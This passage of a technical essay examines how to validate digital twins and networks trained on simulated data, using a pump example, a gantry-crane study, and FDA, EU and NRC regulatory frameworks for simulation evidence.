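*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) notes that a wrong simulator can even produce summaries that look normal. Suppose a pump's vibration is proportional to the width of a bearing defect divided by the damping, and the real damping is twice the simulated one. A real defect 2 millimetres wide then produces the same vibration as a simulated one 1 millimetre wide. The network estimates 1 millimetre with high confidence, and the input check doesn't flag the vibration as unusual.

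O'Callaghan and colleagues use many unlabelled real observations to fit a model of the simulator's error, then train the network to account for that error. Their method depends on choosing a suitable form for the error, and they acknowledge that a good fit doesn't guarantee correct uncertainty estimates. For the pump, measuring the damping directly would be more reliable.

### The gantry-crane study

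Mertens and Denil tested whether engineers can reuse ordinary validation metrics while a machine is in service. They ran their laboratory crane normally ten times and set each metric's alarm limit at its largest value in those runs. To imitate worn bearings, they left the crane unchanged and raised the maximum speed in the simulation by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, so that the real crane appeared too slow. They made ten runs at each setting.

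The average relative error in the crane's position detected a difference of just 2%. The root mean square error detected only differences of at least 10% from position, 5% from speed and 15% from the container's swing. Some other combinations of metric and signal barely worked, even though all the metrics had detected wrong rope lengths in an earlier test done entirely in simulation. Engineers should therefore test their metrics on the real machine with the kind of fault they expect.

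The alarm limits would probably be too low for everyday use. If normal runs vary at random, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the largest of ten earlier values, so a crane that makes 100 trips a day would raise about nine false alarms from each metric. Changing the fault in software also changed the path the controller planned, so the new path may have caused some of the alarms. Mertens and Denil suggest the change in path as a likely reason why some metrics failed.

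After detecting the mismatch, Mertens and Denil re-estimated the crane's maximum speed by minimizing the squared errors in position and speed. The actual maximum was 0.282 metres per second. When the search started from the simulation's value, the estimates averaged 0.294, about 4% too high. Starting from 90% of that value gave an average of 0.279, about 1% too low. A 4% error is larger than the smallest mismatch the check could detect, so a poor starting point could trigger another alarm immediately after the correction. They note that engineers could simply read the maximum speed from the recorded data.

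### When recalibration hides a fault

Recalibrating a twin to a machine with a developing fault can hide the fault. Suppose a healthy pump vibrates at 2 millimetres per second, and a growing bearing defect adds 0.05 each week. With a fixed twin and an alarm limit of 0.5, the residual (measured minus predicted vibration) reaches the limit after ten weeks. If a program instead recalibrates the twin's damping every week, the residual never exceeds 0.05. After 40 weeks the pump vibrates at 4, and the twin predicts the same level. The twin's damping has fallen by half, and if engineers retrain the network on the twin's data, it will learn to classify 4 as healthy.

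Simon and Rinehart run two copies of their engine model to reduce this risk. One adjusts continuously to the engine, and the other is a baseline that receives the new settings only about once per flight. A sudden fault during a flight therefore shows up as a difference from the baseline. But a fault that grows over many flights can still enter the baseline gradually, as it does in the pump example.

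Continuous adjustment can also make a sudden fault harder to detect and locate. Borguet and Léonard report in *Comparison of Adaptive Filters for Gas Turbine Performance Monitoring* that Kalman filters, which update their estimates with each new reading, track slow wear in turbines accurately but detect rapid deterioration late or attribute it to several components.

The engineers can still detect the fault by tracking changes in the twin's parameters. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) describes a system that responds to a large residual by identifying which component's parameter has changed and estimating its new value, which provides the diagnosis. For the pump, the engineers could keep a copy of the twin from the last inspection and order a new inspection if the damping moves more than 20% from the value in that copy. The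 40-week drift would have crossed that limit in the tenth week.

### Responding to an alarm

Updating the twin at every alarm is risky when many alarms are false. With 14 false alarms a day, the pump's twin would refit to random noise at each one. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes between updating at every step, in batches, at fixed intervals and after a detected change. It describes choosing when to update as an open challenge.

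It makes sense to start with responses that take little effort and are easy to reverse. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes this approach for industrial controllers. After an alarm, the system makes a light adjustment and checks performance again. It re-estimates the whole process model only if the adjustment fails. Re-estimation may require disturbing the process or even disconnecting it.

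| Response | When it is useful | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the network's output | The readings are unlike any the engineers have tested | How often the network gives no diagnosis, and how many faults occur at those times |
| Use a simpler method | Operators still need a diagnosis | The simpler method's accuracy in the new conditions |
| Collect labels | Nobody knows whether the diagnoses are still right | Whether the inspections include a random sample of "healthy" diagnoses |
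| Recalibrate the twin | The twin no longer matches a pump that technicians have found healthy | The twin's accuracy on held-out measurements, and the limits for the twin check |
| Retrain the network | Inspections show more errors, or the twin has changed substantially | The network's real accuracy in old and new conditions, and the limits for the input check |

Rejecting an output avoids a wrong diagnosis but leaves the pump without one. If the network rejects 5% of readings and half of all faults occur in those readings, it can catch at most half of the faults, however accurate it is on the rest. The engineers therefore need a fallback, such as a simple alarm that sounds when vibration exceeds a fixed limit. Simon describes similar arrangements for aircraft engines, in which control systems switch to a backup sensor after a failure or keep the engine running at reduced performance. The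 pump's fallback needs its own tests, because a limit of 4 millimetres per second would miss the earlier bearing fault, which produced vibration of only 3.5.

Recalibrating the twin doesn't change the network, which was trained on data from the old twin. If the engineers retrain the network, its features will change, so they must recalculate the distances and limits for the input check and measure the network's accuracy again. Because the network only reads signals and doesn't control the pump, they can test it on recordings from the earlier real trials instead of repeating the trials, as long as they didn't use those recordings for retraining. They will still need new trials in the conditions that caused the alarm.

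## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

The rules for medical devices, automated vehicles and nuclear plants all allow some evidence from simulation. Regulators wrote these rules mainly for simulations that test a finished product, so they give less guidance on digital twins that generate training data.

### How V&V 40 works

The main standard for simulation in medical devices is V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The current edition dates from 2018. Under the standard, the evidence for a model should be in proportion to how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

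The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its own guidance on this standard, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance is final and covers models based on physics or other first principles. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, presented its nine steps in a webinar of the same name:

1. State the question of interest. It must be specific and about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.
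2. Describe the context of use, meaning what the model simulates and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence to collect, such as bench tests or comparisons with clinical data.
5. Set a goal for each part of that evidence, according to the risk.
6. Explain why the planned evidence should be enough. The FDA recommends discussing the plan with its staff at this point.
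7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results are good enough.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility.

Model risk depends on the model's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is high if the simulation alone answers the question and lower if other evidence, such as animal tests, addresses it too. The consequence can range from inconvenience to death. It doesn't depend on the model, so improving a twin can't reduce it, but adding real tests can reduce the twin's influence.

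Companies define levels of rigour for the goals in step 5. Pathmanathan gives the example of how many physical samples a bench test uses, which could be one, several, or enough for statistical conclusions. A medium risk might justify the middle level. The FDA does not require a particular level for any type of submission.

V&V 40 assumes that companies will compare a model with well-controlled bench tests. The FDA accepts a wider range of evidence, including clinical data and calibration results, but a good fit after calibration usually only supplements validation.

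### Simulated training data under the FDA's rules

The FDA classes a network trained on a physics model's output as a hybrid model. Its simulation guidance covers the physics model but not the network. In the FDA's 2024 webinar, the panel recommended assessing the two separately where possible and asking the agency early about the network.

Separate assessments can miss failures in which a network relies on a detail that the twin gets wrong. The trade association AdvaMed raised a related problem in its comments on the guidance. According to RAPS's *Commenters seek improvements*, it asked for advice on submissions that combine several simulation models, to make sure the models work as a whole.

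Pathmanathan listed four uses of simulation in submissions: testing a device, simulating a patient inside a device's software, running virtual clinical trials and building tools that serve many devices. The list did not include generating training data, so a company would have to work out the twin's influence itself. If the network has passed a large test on real patients, errors in the twin matter less because that test should reveal their effects. But if the test included no patients with a rare condition, the twin may be the only evidence of how the network handles that condition, in which case the twin's influence is high there even if it is low overall.

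In separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, the FDA asks companies to describe the sources of their training data, the degree of automation, the results for important subgroups and all known limitations. One limitation it gives as an example is a training set with only a few patients who have a rare form of a disease. A company could likewise disclose that all its examples of a rare condition are simulated. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* adds that companies may use simulated data to check whether a device gives repeatable results, but repeatable results can still be wrong. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalizing the draft was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

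The rules for later updates are more developed. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes the changes a company intends to make and how it will assess them. A plan for the pump's network might allow yearly retraining on data from a recalibrated twin, provided the new version passes a test on a fixed set of real recordings. An unexpected change, such as a new impeller design, would be harder to plan for.

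The FDA has also proposed applying V&V 40's ideas to AI models themselves. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug decisions, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers maintaining a model's credibility over its lifetime. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) describes a seven-step process based on context of use and model risk.

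In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. The paper classifies a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but asks for refinements in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

### The pump as adviser and as automatic shutdown

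The same steps work for the pump. Suppose its water cools a furnace. Stopping the pump unnecessarily could then damage the furnace and endanger people nearby. The engineers could have the network advise technicians or stop the pump automatically.

| Step | Advisory tool | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should technicians inspect this pump on Friday? | Should this pump stop now? |
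| Context of use | Technicians also make weekly rounds, and a simple vibration alarm stays in place | The network's output alone stops the motor |
| Influence | Low | High |
| Consequence of an error | A wasted inspection, or a fault found a few days late | An overheated furnace or a wrecked pump |
| Goal for the twin | Vibration within 0.5 millimetres per second of a healthy pump's at held-out speeds | The same limit in all four health states, on several pumps and during start-up |
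| Goal for real faults | Detect at least 70% | Detect at least 99% |
| Goal for false alarms | At most one a month | At most one in ten years |

The engineers chose the numerical goals because V&V 40 doesn't set any. Showing that a system meets a stricter goal takes far more real data. If the engineers test the advisory tool on 30 independent faults, it can miss up to four and still meet its goal with 95% confidence. To meet the 99% goal with the same confidence, the shutdown system must be tested on 299 independent faults and detect them all. Repeated runs with the same damaged bearing would provide much less evidence than tests on independent faults.

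A low rate of false shutdowns is even harder to demonstrate. Two years of healthy recordings without a false shutdown would show only that the rate is below about 1.5 a year, even if the engineers had used none of the recordings for training. Showing that the rate is below one in ten years would take about 30 years of operation without a false shutdown, assuming that false shutdowns occur at random and at a constant rate. A company with 50 similar pumps could collect that much evidence in just over seven months by running the network as an advisory tool and recording each time it would have stopped a pump.

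The engineers could also reduce the network's influence by requiring a separate vibration switch to trip as well before the pump stops. Both would then have to be wrong at the same time to cause a false shutdown. But the pump would keep running if either missed a real fault.

The two versions also need different rules for untested conditions and updates. The engineers haven't compared the twin with the pump above 1,200 revolutions per minute. In that range, the advisory tool could mark its diagnoses as untested, but the shutdown system should no longer be able to stop the pump, and a simpler device should protect it instead. After retraining, the shutdown system should only give advice until it has passed new trials.

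### Automated vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a procedure for assessing the simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to validate its driving system. The manufacturer has to show what the tools can do and how accurately they reproduce real data. It also has to show that the tools' data and algorithms are sound, that its staff can use the tools properly and that the tools suit their intended use. Assessors also consider how much harm an error could cause and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system, two factors much like those that V&V 40 uses to define model risk.

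Manufacturers that use simulation must still do some physical testing. Approval under the EU regulation involves tests on tracks and public roads. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows simulation especially for situations that are difficult to create on a track or road. The manufacturer must show that the simulation tool is valid for the situation in question by comparing its results with physical tests, and must also carry out the physical tests that the regulation itself requires.

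These credibility rules apply to simulations used to validate a driving system, so a company could train its network in a crude simulator without assessing that simulator the same way. This is reasonable if independent tests would reveal the resulting errors. It is riskier if the company also validates the network in that simulator, because only physical tests could then reveal the errors, and physical tests cover relatively few situations.

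A tool's credibility also applies only to its stated scope, so a comparison of simulated and real braking on dry roads would not cover braking on ice. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to manage new versions of their tools and to report safety problems once vehicles are in service.

### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long-standing guidance, Regulatory Guide 1.203, for the computer codes that companies use to analyse reactor accidents. Under the guide, developers identify the physical processes that matter in an accident, compare the code with experiments and judge whether results from small test rigs apply to a full-sized plant. The last step addresses conditions outside the tested range. But the guide covers only the codes, so a company that trained a network on a code's output would still have to justify the network separately.

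The NRC has published a review of digital-twin technology and supported research at Purdue University on recognizing cyberattacks from reactor data. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy, from systems that inform human decisions to systems that act without people. The plan prepares the agency to review such systems but does not set an accuracy standard for them.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of Purdue's small research reactor, PUR-1. This was the first US reactor that the NRC licensed to run with fully digital instruments and controls, but that licence isn't an approval of the twin. The team combined physics models with faster models trained on the physics models' output, and compared several parts of the twin with measurements.

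| Prediction | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron flux from the physics simulation | More than 60 gold foils irradiated in the reactor | 6.75% |
| Neutron flux from a neural network | The physics simulation | 3.62% |
| Neutron flux from the same network | Gold-foil measurements | 17.81% |
| Water temperature near the pool's surface | Earlier measurements over five hours | 1.37% |
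| Reactor power from the whole twin | Two runs through a cycle of 0, 10, 65 and 0% power | 9.2% |

The neural network learned from about 2,500 simulated runs, and its error was almost five times as large against real measurements as against the simulation. Part of the reason may be that the foils were at the boundary of the core, and the network's largest errors against the simulation were near control rods, the neutron source and the edges of the simulated region. The physics simulation was much closer to the foil measurements than the network was, so the network probably added most of the error. A regulator who saw only the network's 3.62% error against the simulation would greatly overestimate its accuracy at the foil positions.

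The temperature result is weaker than its average error of 1.37% implies. The measured water temperature rose linearly by only 1 °C, from about 26.2 to 27.2 °C, and the average error was about 0.4 °C, more than a third of that rise. Predicting a constant 26.7 °C would have given a smaller average error, about 0.9%.

The 9.2% difference in power just meets the target the team had set itself, an overall accuracy above 90%, but an average over a whole cycle can hide larger errors during changes of power. The test covered start-up, steady running and shutdown at up to 65% power, but not an accident.

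The twin also has no direct control over the reactor. It receives reactor data through a one-way link and sends commands only to a separate testbed, which can move a small rod in the reactor pool. This is a sensible way to study automatic control without connecting the twin to the reactor's own control system. Theos and colleagues conclude that offline validation is not enough, and that engineers must periodically check learned models against new operating data and retrain them if necessary.

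### Test data that developers never see

In any industry, a company that holds its own test data can keep adjusting a model until it passes. In *CTF4Nuclear*, Price, Riva and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes published results in nuclear machine learning hard to trust. Developers often choose their own datasets and can see both the training and the test data, and nobody else can tell how many versions they tried before reporting the best one.

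CTF4Nuclear is a public benchmark with test data that developers never see. An independent referee scores their predictions on 12 measures, including performance with noisy or limited data. One measure tests predictions at parameter values between those in the training data, and another tests predictions at values outside that range. In the first results, for a simulated molten-salt reactor, most methods did worse on average than repeating the last observed value. The exceptions were methods based on Koopman theory, which approximates complicated behaviour with linear equations.

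Withholding test data prevents one kind of overfitting but doesn't make simulated data realistic. Price and colleagues count two real facilities among their five systems, but the data for one, a research reactor, come from a simulation, and those for the other, a test loop, combine simulation output with real sensor readings. A method could therefore score well by learning errors that the simulated training and test data share.

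The pump's engineers could use the same idea on a small scale by giving an outside laboratory 20 recordings of real faults. The laboratory would report only the final score and would need new recordings after each failed attempt, as with held-out conditions for the twin.

### Who decides how much is enough

Requiring stronger evidence for riskier uses has advantages over setting one accuracy requirement for every model. A single requirement would be either needlessly expensive for an advisory tool or dangerously lax for an automatic shutdown system. Companies also have to state the question and plan their evidence before they see the results, which makes it harder to pick favourable tests afterwards. If they discuss the plan with the regulator, they can correct a weak test before paying for it.

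The main objection is that the procedure leaves the threshold for acceptance to judgment. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser on the 2024 webinar's panel, acknowledged that V&V 40 has no quantitative method for rating a model's overall credibility and that the justification can be "somewhat subjective". Risk levels also don't always match evidence levels. For example, a company might rate a risk as medium-high but have only three levels of evidence to choose from. Pathmanathan recommended the higher level by default but said that companies could try to justify any of them. Companies can also argue that their evidence is adequate after missing one of their goals.

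These judgments can greatly change how strong the evidence must be. Suppose one reviewer rates the pump's risk as medium and accepts tests on three damaged bearings, while another rates it as high and asks for 30. If the network detects the fault in every bearing tested, testing three shows with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 37% of such faults. Testing 30 raises that figure to 90%.

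More published examples would help reviewers make consistent decisions. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) works through the procedure for part of a knee implant, using a model to identify the worst-case size for fatigue testing. The FDA said in the webinar that it hoped to publish its own examples.

Companies can make the remaining judgment easier to examine by stating their goals in terms of harm. Suppose the pump develops a dangerous fault once every five years. A network that detects 99% of these faults would miss one every 500 years on average, and one that detects 70% would miss one about every 17 years. Someone still has to decide which figure is acceptable, but the regulator and the company can debate that more usefully than whether a risk is "medium" or "high".
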